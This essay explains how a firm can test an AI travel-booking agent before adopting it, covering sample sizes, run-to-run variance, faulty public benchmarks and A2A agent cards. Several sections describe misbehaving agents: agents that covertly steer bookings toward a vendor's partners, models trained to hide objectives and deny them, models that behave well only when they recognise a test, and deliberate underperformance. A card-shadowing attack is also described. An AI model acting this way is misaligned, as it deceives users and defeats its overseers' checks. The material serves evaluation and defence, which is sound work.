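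How good the agent needs to be depends on what the firm would do without it. Suppose an employee takes half an hour to book a trip, which costs the firm €15, and gets 4% of bookings wrong, with each mistake costing €80 on average. Booking by hand then costs an average of €18.20 per trip. If the agent costs €1 per booking and an employee's check costs another €3, the agent is cheaper as long as fewer than about 18% of its bookings go wrong (14.20/80). A firm that compared only two agents might adopt the better one even if both cost more than booking by hand.

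The firm should pick the test tasks at random from its own trips rather than rely on the ones a manager remembers. If a fifth of all trips involve several cities, about a fifth of the sample should too. The firm should also test the agent with everything the agent relies on, including any other agents it calls. In Mittal's example, three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, so the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

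Mittal also suggests giving an agent tasks whose answers the caller already knows. Here, an employee can find the answer by searching for the cheapest comparable room at the same hour as the agent, since prices change during the day. This search also shows how the agent compares with booking by hand. A rival agent should be tested on the same trips at the same time.

The firm should read the agent's record of its actions as well as the result. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that when researchers had a language model check full transcripts from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The final scores alone would not have revealed this. For the consultancy, a good record can show whether the agent saw the cheaper room and passed it over, or never visited the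 site that listed it. Many agents don't provide such a record, so it's worth checking for one before the trial starts.

At first, the agent should only search and propose, while an employee pays. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, illustrates the risk of giving an agent more access. In its example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and the ACSC advises organisations to deploy them in stages. The consultancy could next let the agent pay for bookings under €200, and raise the limit later.

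### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the agent books 40 trips without a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 7.2%. In general, if an agent has no failures in *n* runs, the firm can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Forty bookings without a failure rule out failure rates above about 7.5%, and 300, a year of trips, rule out rates above about 1%.

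By the same reasoning, it is hard to detect a rare but serious failure, such as an agent paying twice for one trip in a thousand. The consultancy would need 2,995 runs, or about ten years of trips, to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A spending limit protects against such failures much better than a longer trial does.

If the agent gets 4 of 40 bookings wrong, its observed failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 24%. That interval includes the break-even rate of 18%, so the firm still can't tell whether the agent is worth having. With 10 failures in 100 bookings, the interval would be 5% to 17.6%, and the firm could just about conclude that it is.

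Comparing two agents usually takes more tasks. If their success rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of tasks each agent needs is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

This gives an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, it gives these figures:

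| Rival's success rate | Tasks per agent |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 60 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 95% | about 430 |
| 93% | about 1,350 |
| 91% | about 13,500 |

The formula assumes that each agent gets different tasks. Giving both agents the same trips reduces the noise from some trips being harder than others, and only the trips on which one agent succeeds and the other fails help to tell them apart. If the 90% and 93% agents get different results on just 5% of trips, about 430 trips are enough instead of 1,350. McNemar's test is a standard method for such data. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it to compare how consistently agents solve the same tasks under different settings.

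The firm may not need to detect such a small difference. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed benchmark results to see how early an evaluator could have stopped and still picked the right agent from a pair. Early decisions had to be wrong at most 5% of the time, cover every type of task and leave at most a quarter of comparisons unresolved. Meeting these requirements took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, 25% in τ-bench and 90% in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough.

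These figures apply when a one-task lead counts as a win. Huang needed fewer SWE-bench Lite tasks when requiring a lead of 5 or 10 percentage points. The consultancy should therefore decide beforehand how large a lead would justify paying more for one agent, and accept "unresolved" as a possible result. If it wants a lead of 5 points and one agent is ahead by 4 after 100 trips, it should keep testing or choose on price.

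Estimating one agent's score can take fewer tasks than choosing between two similar agents. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) gives an example in which 60 of a benchmark's 296 tasks, selected by category, produced a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full result. Running the smaller set cost $20 instead of $114. This looks like a favourable case, because a random sample of 60 would typically be off by four or five points if the agent solved about half the tasks. Running the agent costs little compared with paying someone to check its work. At the original 39 cents per task, 2,995 runs would cost about $1,150, but an employee who spent five minutes on each record would need 250 hours.

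### Repeating the same task

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 agent set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. Scores varied even when the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, was set to zero. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, and then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

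If an agent has a 90% chance of booking a trip correctly each time, it has only a 43% chance of booking it correctly eight times in a row (0.9<sup>8</sup>). Another agent with a 90% score might always succeed on nine of ten trips and always fail on the other one. The second agent is much easier to use, because the firm can find out which trips it fails on and book them by hand. The firm can only tell the two agents apart by running each task more than once.

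Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. For example, an agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at a task has a pass@2 of 100%, because every possible pair of attempts includes a success, and a pass^2 of 60%, because both attempts succeed in 6 of the 10 pairs. The agent's overall result on each measure is the average across tasks.

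In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% on all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 10% (0.635<sup>5</sup>), so most of the failures came from tasks that were consistently difficult for the agent. The corresponding figures for a weaker agent, DeepSWE-preview, were 34.4% and 15.5%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time.

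Newer models still have the problem on some tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one category, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. In another, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts.

Rewording a request can also change the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using five runs of each original instruction and five paraphrases of it. Most models handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well, but many were sensitive to superficial changes in wording. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, even though accuracy rose considerably. The consultancy should therefore let several employees write the test requests in their own words, as they will when they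 use the agent.

Repeats do use up runs that the firm could have spent on new trips. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. With *T* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

√[(0.143 + 0.040/*K*) / *T*]

This comes to 4.3 percentage points for 100 different tasks attempted once each and 8.7 points for 20 tasks attempted five times each, although both designs use 100 runs. The 3/*n* rule has the same weakness, because 100 clean runs on 20 trips are weaker evidence about the firm's other trips than 100 clean runs on 100 trips. A sensible compromise would be to run 100 different trips once and repeat ten of them four more times.

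### Why a public score is a poor substitute

Relying on published benchmark scores saves a firm the cost of testing, but a two-point lead in those scores may be chance, because most papers report only one run per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. The cost of each run discourages repeats. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and a pass through the related SWE-bench Multimodal cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800.

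The tests themselves may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks an agent to fix 500 real software problems and checks each fix with tests that the agent can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, the tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so an agent that fixed the problem using a different name would fail.

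That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. An agent that solved all the others could hardly score above 84% without luck or prior knowledge, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed. For the same reason, we can learn little from the audit about tests that accept bad fixes.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A firm's own trial on next month's trips largely avoids this problem, because no model has trained on them.

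OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), while human engineers marked 249 (34.1%). This time, the faults included tests that let incomplete fixes pass, so scores could be too high as well as too low. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. The company has an interest in how these benchmarks rank its models, but its first audit includes examples that outsiders can check.

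τ-bench, a benchmark closer to the consultancy's needs, has similar faults. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and used only the other 26.

Even a flawless benchmark may not have tested the agent on offer. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, so a chooser learns little about how well a vendor's agent works from the advertised score of its base model.

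### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, intended for AI developers, outside evaluators and organisations that adopt AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says better evaluation reports should also inform purchasing decisions. Public comments closed on 31 March. In theirs, the Princeton researchers asked for repeated runs, varied wording and reports of the worst outcomes as well as the average. NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will initially focus on models that handle images and text.

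NAAIMES advises evaluators to imitate the conditions of real use, calculate the sample size they need and check automatic grading against human judgement. Its advice does not cover tests of agents, which it says raise additional problems, or "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way. Testing whether an agent favours a partner hotel is a propensity evaluation, so a buyer who followed the advice perfectly could measure an agent's competence very well without measuring whether it acts in the buyer's interest.

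Rabanser and colleagues suggest that firms set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to normal use, with higher minimums for agents that act without supervision. They think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system. Their measures don't cover loyalty either, and they note that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

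### What a trial can expose

A small trial is enough to reject a very incompetent agent. Suppose the consultancy accepts any agent that gets at least 17 of 20 trips right. An agent that is right 95% of the time will pass about 98% of trials, while one that is right 60% of the time will pass fewer than 2%. Twenty trips also give a fair idea of the agent's usual speed and cost, though the firm should look at the slowest and most expensive runs too. Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computing that agents used varied widely between runs of the same task.

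A trial can expose crude bias as well. Suppose the agent follows the same 15% partner rule as the traveller's agent, and a partner's hotel within that limit is available on one trip in five. The chance that no such hotel is available in 20 trips is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. An employee who does their own search for each trip is very likely to find at least one overpriced booking, as long as the markup exceeds the 3% the firm tolerates.

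One overpriced booking could still be a random mistake, but random mistakes shouldn't keep favouring the same company. If ten hotel groups each own a tenth of the comparable rooms, three random mistakes have only a 1% chance of all favouring the same group. If the firm sees this pattern, it should read the record to see whether the agent saw the cheaper rooms, and ask the vendor whether it receives money from that group.

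A subtler bias is much harder to catch. If the agent steers only one trip in 50, a 20-trip trial will miss it about 67% of the time, and if the agent adds a 2% markup to every trip, each trip would still count as a success. The agent may also behave differently if it or its vendor can recognise the trial.

The results also go out of date when the vendor changes the agent. Mittal proposes that a change of model should invalidate earlier evidence and trigger a new test. The consultancy won't always hear about such a change, so it could keep checking the agent each month on a few trips with known answers. It can add these results to its earlier evidence only while the agent stays the same.

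## Why passing a trial does not show what an agent pursues

Suppose that in the consultancy's trial of 20 trips, the agent always books the right dates, and the employee who repeats each search never finds a comparable room that is much cheaper. The firm then has good evidence that the agent is competent, but much weaker evidence about its goals, because an agent that favours a partner could have booked the same 20 rooms.

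### Different goals, same bookings

Compare a loyal agent, which always books the cheapest comparable room, with one that follows the 15% partner rule:

| Situation | Loyal agent books | Agent with the 15% rule books |
|---|---|---|
| The partner has no room | Cheapest room | Cheapest room |
| The partner's room is the cheapest | Partner's room | Partner's room |
| The partner's room costs 30% more | Cheapest room | Cheapest room |
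| The partner's room costs 12.5% more | Cheapest room | Partner's room |

The two agents behave differently only in the last situation. A thousand bookings in the other three would show that an agent can book hotels, but not whether it is loyal.

The same problem also arises when nobody has planted a preference. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, the agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level. In any trial that left the coin there, the agent would have appeared to be pursuing the coin.

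Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many goals may fit an agent's behaviour in a single fixed setting. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, an agent makes the same choices whether it counts its rewards in dollars or cents. The ambiguity matters when two goals lead to the same actions in one setting but different actions in another.

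A tester can remove the second kind of ambiguity by changing the setting. Amin and Singh prove that a tester who can arrange the setting freely needs only a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent usually, but not always, picks the better option, observing it in sufficiently different settings can reveal its rewards up to a constant.

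The earlier scoring rule, in which *w* is how much user value an agent gives up per extra euro of commission, shows why so few experiments can be enough. Suppose a partner's room pays the vendor €10 more than a rival room and is worth €5 less to the traveller. If the agent books the rival room, its *w* must be below 0.5. The next task can then use a €2.50 difference in value to test whether *w* is below 0.25. If *w* starts between 0 and 1, five such tasks, each halving the possible range, narrow it to about 0.03.

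But the tester has to know the commissions and choose the prices, and the agent has to follow its rule consistently. The consultancy can only use the hotels on the market. Amin and Singh also consider testers with a limited choice of settings, and find that picking each new test for the information it adds works nearly as well as the best possible plan. The consultancy should therefore look for trips where a loyal agent and a disloyal one would book different rooms.

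### How long an ordinary trial takes to reveal a conflict

If the vendor's interests conflict with the consultancy's on 2% of trips, and the agent sides with the vendor on half of those, it steers 1% of all trips. By the same calculation as for rare failures, the consultancy would need 299 trips, about a year of bookings, to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one such case.

It also has to recognise the case. If the employee finds the cheaper room only one time in five, the firm detects steering on 0.2% of trips and needs 1,497 of them, or about five years. A trial made up entirely of trips with a conflict is far shorter:

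| Trips in the trial | Employee recognises every case | Employee recognises one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips | 299 | 1,497 |
| Only trips with a conflict | 5 | 29 |

Choosing the right tasks therefore helps much more than running a longer trial.

### Building tasks that force a choice

In their flight-booking tests, Wu and colleagues used only tasks with a conflict. They list seven kinds of conflict, and several don't involve choosing between two prices. The sponsor's product may have a flaw the user would want to know about, or a sponsor may sell a service for a problem the model can solve itself. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the unnecessary service 31% of the time. The consultancy could ask its agent how to get from Lisbon airport to a hotel by metro, then see whether the agent answers or offers a paid transfer.

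A model might recommend a sponsoring airline because of its reputation rather than its payments. Wu and colleagues ruled this out by choosing the sponsors at random for each trial. A tester can similarly repeat a single request and change only who profits.

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) built an audit tool for online travel companies. A simulated traveller considered each trip twice, once with a message from a model that knew about the commission and once with a bare factual description. With a Qwen model playing the traveller, the commission-aware message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, or a net 11 of 143 pairs. With a Llama model, the increase was 3.5 points, which became statistically significant only when Liu extended the test to 270 pairs.

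These figures probably don't measure the effect of commission alone. The factual description contained no sales language, so some of the difference may come from livelier writing, which could also have sold trips for a vendor that earned no commission. Liu used trips the traveller was on the borderline between accepting and rejecting, where a message is most likely to matter. A cleaner test would keep the sales style the same and change only which hotel pays commission.

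A travel company can run that test on its own agent, but the consultancy can't change who pays the vendor, so it can only look for pairs of trips that occur naturally. Suppose it finds 40 pairs with similar price differences. In each pair, the more expensive room belongs to a suspected partner on one trip and to an unconnected hotel on the other. If the agent picks only the partner's expensive room in nine pairs and only the unconnected hotel's in one, the consultancy has reason to be suspicious. A split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time if ownership made no difference. But no two hotels are alike, so the consultancy still has to consider whether the partner's rooms were better.

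A vendor's interest is easiest to guess when the vendor sells its own product. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents chose between companies' software development kits (SDKs), which are sets of tools for building on each company's models. Given a free choice, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's SDK more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched, while Claude kept its preference. Each model may know its maker's tools best, and choosing them could be a sensible way to avoid mistakes, so the preference doesn't necessarily show loyalty to the maker.

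Often the chooser doesn't know what to test for. The consultancy can guess that a hotel group might pay the agent's vendor, and it could check ten groups with 50 tasks, five per group. But the money might come from a travel insurer or a company that buys booking data, and a test of hotels would reveal neither. It would also miss an unsuitable default. To find one, the consultancy has to vary the needs it tests, for example by including trips that it is likely to cancel.

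Even a well-chosen conflict may not trigger the bias. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight 74% of the time to users who seemed well off, but only 27% of the time to those who seemed poor. A trial run entirely by junior staff on tight budgets could therefore miss steering that affects the firm's partners. Asking for a neutral table also almost eliminated sponsored recommendations in the tests by Maier and colleagues. If an employee asks for a table during the trial but later lets the agent book without one, the trial will not have tested how the agent behaves in actual use.

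### Searching for an objective that someone has hidden

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). The researchers gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in unintended ways, and trained the model to conceal that objective. Four teams of specialists then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

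This is encouraging for specialists, but a customer lacks some of the methods that Marks and colleagues used, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue raw text outside any conversation. Both can reveal information that a model withholds as an assistant, but they require control over the exact text the model receives. In another exercise, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

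Sheshadri and colleagues made such searches repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

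The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could chat with the target and set its system prompt. Adding the best tool, which used a second model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

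The investigator easily found behaviours that showed up in many replies, such as flattery. It did much worse on models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. When it could only chat with these models, it rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. A travel agent that steered only customers with corporate accounts would be similarly hard to catch in a trial from a personal account.

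A chooser is in a worse position than this investigator, which knew there was something to find and could set the system prompt. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely, so the success rates are at best a rough guide to commercial agents.

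An automated audit can also give very different results depending on its setup. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studies Petri, a tool in which one model (the auditor) invents a situation, a second (the target) responds to it, and others judge the response. The study tested whether the target would cheat on impossible coding tasks, scoring it from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration reduced the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of models. Giving it records of the target's earlier test results raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1 in another.

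Those records may not have caused the increase, since a short summary of the earlier test, without the results, produced most of it. Neither the records nor the summary consistently affected the other two behaviours that Slater and colleagues studied. A buyer who receives a low score from such an audit should therefore ask how the auditor was set up and whether other setups gave similar scores.

### When an agent recognises the test

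Auditors give models real codebases partly because models may realize they are being tested if the situation is artificial. Slater and colleagues call this a growing concern as models become more capable, although the judges in their audits saw few signs of it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if an agent's behaviour depends on any clue that a test is under way, a finite test can show only that the agent belongs to a group of possible agents that all behave well under those conditions. Some of them may behave quite differently elsewhere, and a better score doesn't help to tell them apart. An agent may behave differently without intending to deceive anyone, because it has learned to handle the tidy requests common in tests better than ordinary ones.

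To show that such an agent is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and to behave differently when the same intention was only implied. Because this behaviour was trained in, the experiment doesn't show how common it is in products. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that, although passing a test doesn't prove an agent's loyalty, tests remain useful because failing one reveals a real fault.

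The vendor can create the same problem even if the model plays no part in it. If the vendor's server can recognise a reviewer's account, it can return an unbiased ranking to that account and the partner's hotels to everyone else.

The consultancy can protect itself fairly well by letting the agent book ordinary trips from ordinary accounts, then choosing one booking in five at random and having an employee repeat the search straight away. The agent has already acted by the time the firm chooses, so it can't have behaved better on the trips that the firm checks. But random checks lose the advantage of selecting tasks with a conflict. If the agent steers only 1% of trips, the firm again needs 299 checks to have a 95% chance of including a steered trip. The firm could use a few deliberate conflict tasks to look for common kinds of steering, and random checks to look for behaviour that appears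 only in normal use.

### When the agent changes after the trial

A trial also can't reveal a preference that the agent acquires later, when the vendor changes the model, the system prompt or its partners. Trial results become less reliable with time, though Mittal goes a little too far in writing that testing an agent "says nothing about tomorrow", since most agents probably won't change overnight.

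Even a model's name may not identify a fixed product. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas Wu and colleagues' results imply a rate of about 71%. With 100 trials, the standard error is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Maier and colleagues call GPT-4o "a moving target" because the name covers several versions, and they suspect that later safety training reduced the rate, which would have helped users. Differences between the two experiments may also have contributed, since Maier and colleagues found that small technical choices could shift their results by tens of percentage points.

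The firm can keep testing the agent. Mittal suggests that evidence about an agent should expire, for example after thirty days. Repeated testing would catch many changes, but it costs money. An agent that gets 5% of bookings wrong costs the consultancy €8 per trip in total, compared with €18.20 for booking by hand, so it saves €10.20 per trip, or €3,060 a year.

Suppose a full search for a cheaper comparable room takes an employee 20 minutes and costs €10. Searching for every trip would use up almost the whole saving. Repeating a 20-trip trial every month would cost €2,400 a year, while checking a random fifth of all bookings would cost €600.

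Whether the random checks are worthwhile depends on how often the agent steers. Suppose that after a contract with a new partner, the agent steers one trip in ten, at a cost of €60 each time, as in the traveller's case. The firm then loses €1,800 a year, or about €900 in the first six months. In those six months it will have checked 30 bookings, with a 96% chance that at least one was steered, but it may need several more cases to rule out an innocent mistake.

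If the agent steers only one trip in a hundred, the firm loses about €180 a year. The €600 checks would cost more than they could save and would have only a 45% chance of including a steered trip within a year, so the firm might reasonably decide to skip them. A vendor with a thousand such customers could then earn commissions on 3,000 steered trips a year, even though no single customer had a financial reason to pay for the checks.

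## What agent cards and labels say, and what they leave out

Repeated checks cost every customer money, so it would be cheaper if the vendor described its agent accurately once and every chooser could rely on the description. Two different kinds of document, both called "agent cards", might do this. One is a file that other software reads to find an agent and send it work. The other is written for people, somewhat like a food label. A vendor could fill in both truthfully and still not reveal the travel agent's 15% rule.

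### The card that software reads

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and pass on tasks. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), over 150 organisations back it, and Huawei uses it to connect the assistant on its devices with agents inside apps.

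Suppose the traveller asks a general assistant to arrange her trip, and the assistant looks for a specialist. It fetches the travel agent's card from a standard place on the vendor's website and uses the card to decide whether to hand over the task. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, points out that the card's text goes into the assistant's model and is the only information the assistant has for deciding where to send the work.

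In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) count 14 fields in an agent card, eight of them required. The explanations below follow Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The travel agent's entries are invented.

| Field | Required | What it contains | Travel agent's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | A readable name | Trip Booker |
| Description | Yes | The agent's purpose, in free text | "Finds and books the best trip for your budget" |
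| Supported interfaces | Yes | Addresses where software can reach the agent | The vendor's server |
| Version | Yes | The agent's version | 3.2 |
| Capabilities | Yes | Technical options and extensions | Sends results as it finds them |
| Default input modes | Yes | Formats it accepts | Text |
| Default output modes | Yes | Formats it returns | Text |
| Skills | Yes | Name, description and keywords for each ability | "Search hotels", "Book hotel" |
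| Provider | No | The organisation and its website | The vendor's name |
| Documentation address | No | Where to read more | A help page |
| Security schemes | No | Ways for a caller to log in | A password-like key |
| Security requirements | No | Which of these the caller must use | The key |
| Signatures | No | Digital signatures on the card | One |
| Icon address | No | A picture | A suitcase |

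A valid card doesn't have to name the company behind the agent, because the provider field is optional. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version of the card with no provider or signature field. The vendor chooses the version number, and the field's definition doesn't require it to change when the base model or system prompt does. Trip Booker could therefore remain "3.2" even if its vendor signed a contract with a hotel group and changed the system prompt.

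The card only hints at reliability through its list of skills, which Google Cloud defines as things the agent is "likely to succeed at", and it gives no figure for how likely. It omits the system prompt by design. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the standard as a way for "potentially opaque" agents to cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This is reasonable, because few companies would join if they had to publish their prompts. But a vendor could disclose a partner rule in one sentence and keep the rest of its prompt private.

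Few A2A cards are public so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. This is consistent with the foundation's figure of 150 organisations, since many agents run inside a firm's own network, where such a search can't find them. Still, an outsider who wanted to compare travel agents by their cards would find very few.

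### What a signature proves

To sign a card, the vendor puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces. It then computes a signature from that text with a private key that only the vendor has. The assistant puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the wording since the vendor signed it, the check fails.

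Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a fake card copies a trusted one but changes the server address, so the work goes to the attacker. The original signature wouldn't match the changed card, but the attacker could sign the fake with their own key, so the assistant still has to know which key belongs to the real vendor. Ghumare writes that signing protects the card's integrity but leaves the client to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. The Agentic AI Foundation's description of signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification" is therefore a little too strong.

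Even when checked with the right key, a signature proves only that the vendor published the card's text. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims. The travel agent's vendor can sign "Finds and books the best trip for your budget", and every check will succeed even if the claim is false. The signature would make it harder for the vendor to deny the claim later, which could help a customer who kept a copy and wanted a refund.

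Many cards may have no signature. AG2's *Card Signing*, a manual page for an agent-building framework, says developers must switch on signing and signature checking separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls signing a baseline rather than a guarantee, since it protects only signed cards and is voluntary.

### Adding reliability, a test and an expiry date

Mittal compares A2A, MCP and function calling, the format in which a developer describes tools to a model. All three describe how to call a skill, but Mittal complains that A2A and MCP have no field for how often it works. None of the three has a place for the conditions under which the skill works badly, the evidence behind a claim about it, the date when the claim expires or any sign that others trust the provider. A2A's signatures don't really change this, because they show who made a claim, not how good the evidence for it is.

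Mittal proposes a richer descriptor for each skill, and gives the example of an agent that summarises clauses in contracts:

- reliability of about 0.91
- the name, size and date of the test that produced this figure
- a warning that accuracy falls when the text is longer than about 8,000 tokens
- model version 3.2
- valid for thirty days

Mittal considers the evidence the most important part, because anyone can write "0.91". The size of the test matters too. A caller who saw 0.91 on one card and 0.88 on another, each from 100 tasks, would have little reason to prefer the first, because a gap that small could easily be chance.

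The version and expiry date are meant to guard against a vendor quietly swapping its model. Neither can reveal a swap that the vendor doesn't report, because the caller can't see which model is running. But the expiry date at least ensures that old evidence lapses after a month.

A vendor could add these entries to an A2A card without breaking anything, because agents that don't understand them can ignore them. Mittal deliberately kept the descriptor small, after more elaborate formats for describing web services in the 2000s proved too formal for wide adoption. But Mittal leaves a reference schema to future work, so vendors don't have a common format yet.

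Trip Booker's vendor could truthfully publish a reliability of 0.97 if its test counts every booking with the right dates and place as a success. Under the consultancy's rule, a booking fails if a comparable room was more than 3% cheaper. If the test used that rule, the traveller could also learn something about loyalty from the same field. But the vendor chooses the test and has no reason to use the consultancy's rule.

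### Cards for people, and directories of agents

Documents written for people are older than agent cards. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) traces them to model cards, which appeared in 2019 and describe a model's intended use, its performance across groups of people and its known limitations. IBM's FactSheets date from the same year. Data cards, which do the same for datasets, followed in 2022. System cards cover the risks of a whole deployed system.

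A card for the base model is a poor guide to an agent that another party built on it. *Policy Cards* (2025) notes that agents built on the same model can behave differently depending on the constraints they operate under. It also criticizes existing cards for describing a system's training or testing but not the rules it must follow in use, and proposes a machine-readable card for those rules. A firm could use one to state that its travel-booking agent must book the cheapest comparable room. The firm would still need a way to check whether the agent complied.

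Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, propose an agent card for companies that have lost track of their own agents. Their employer, Credo AI, sells software for AI governance. They interviewed ten practitioners, who wanted something like a nutrition label with these entries:

- owner and developer
- risk assessment
- inputs, outputs, abilities and expected behaviour
- the tools and other agents it interacts with
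- level of autonomy
- evidence of least privilege, meaning that the agent has only the access it needs

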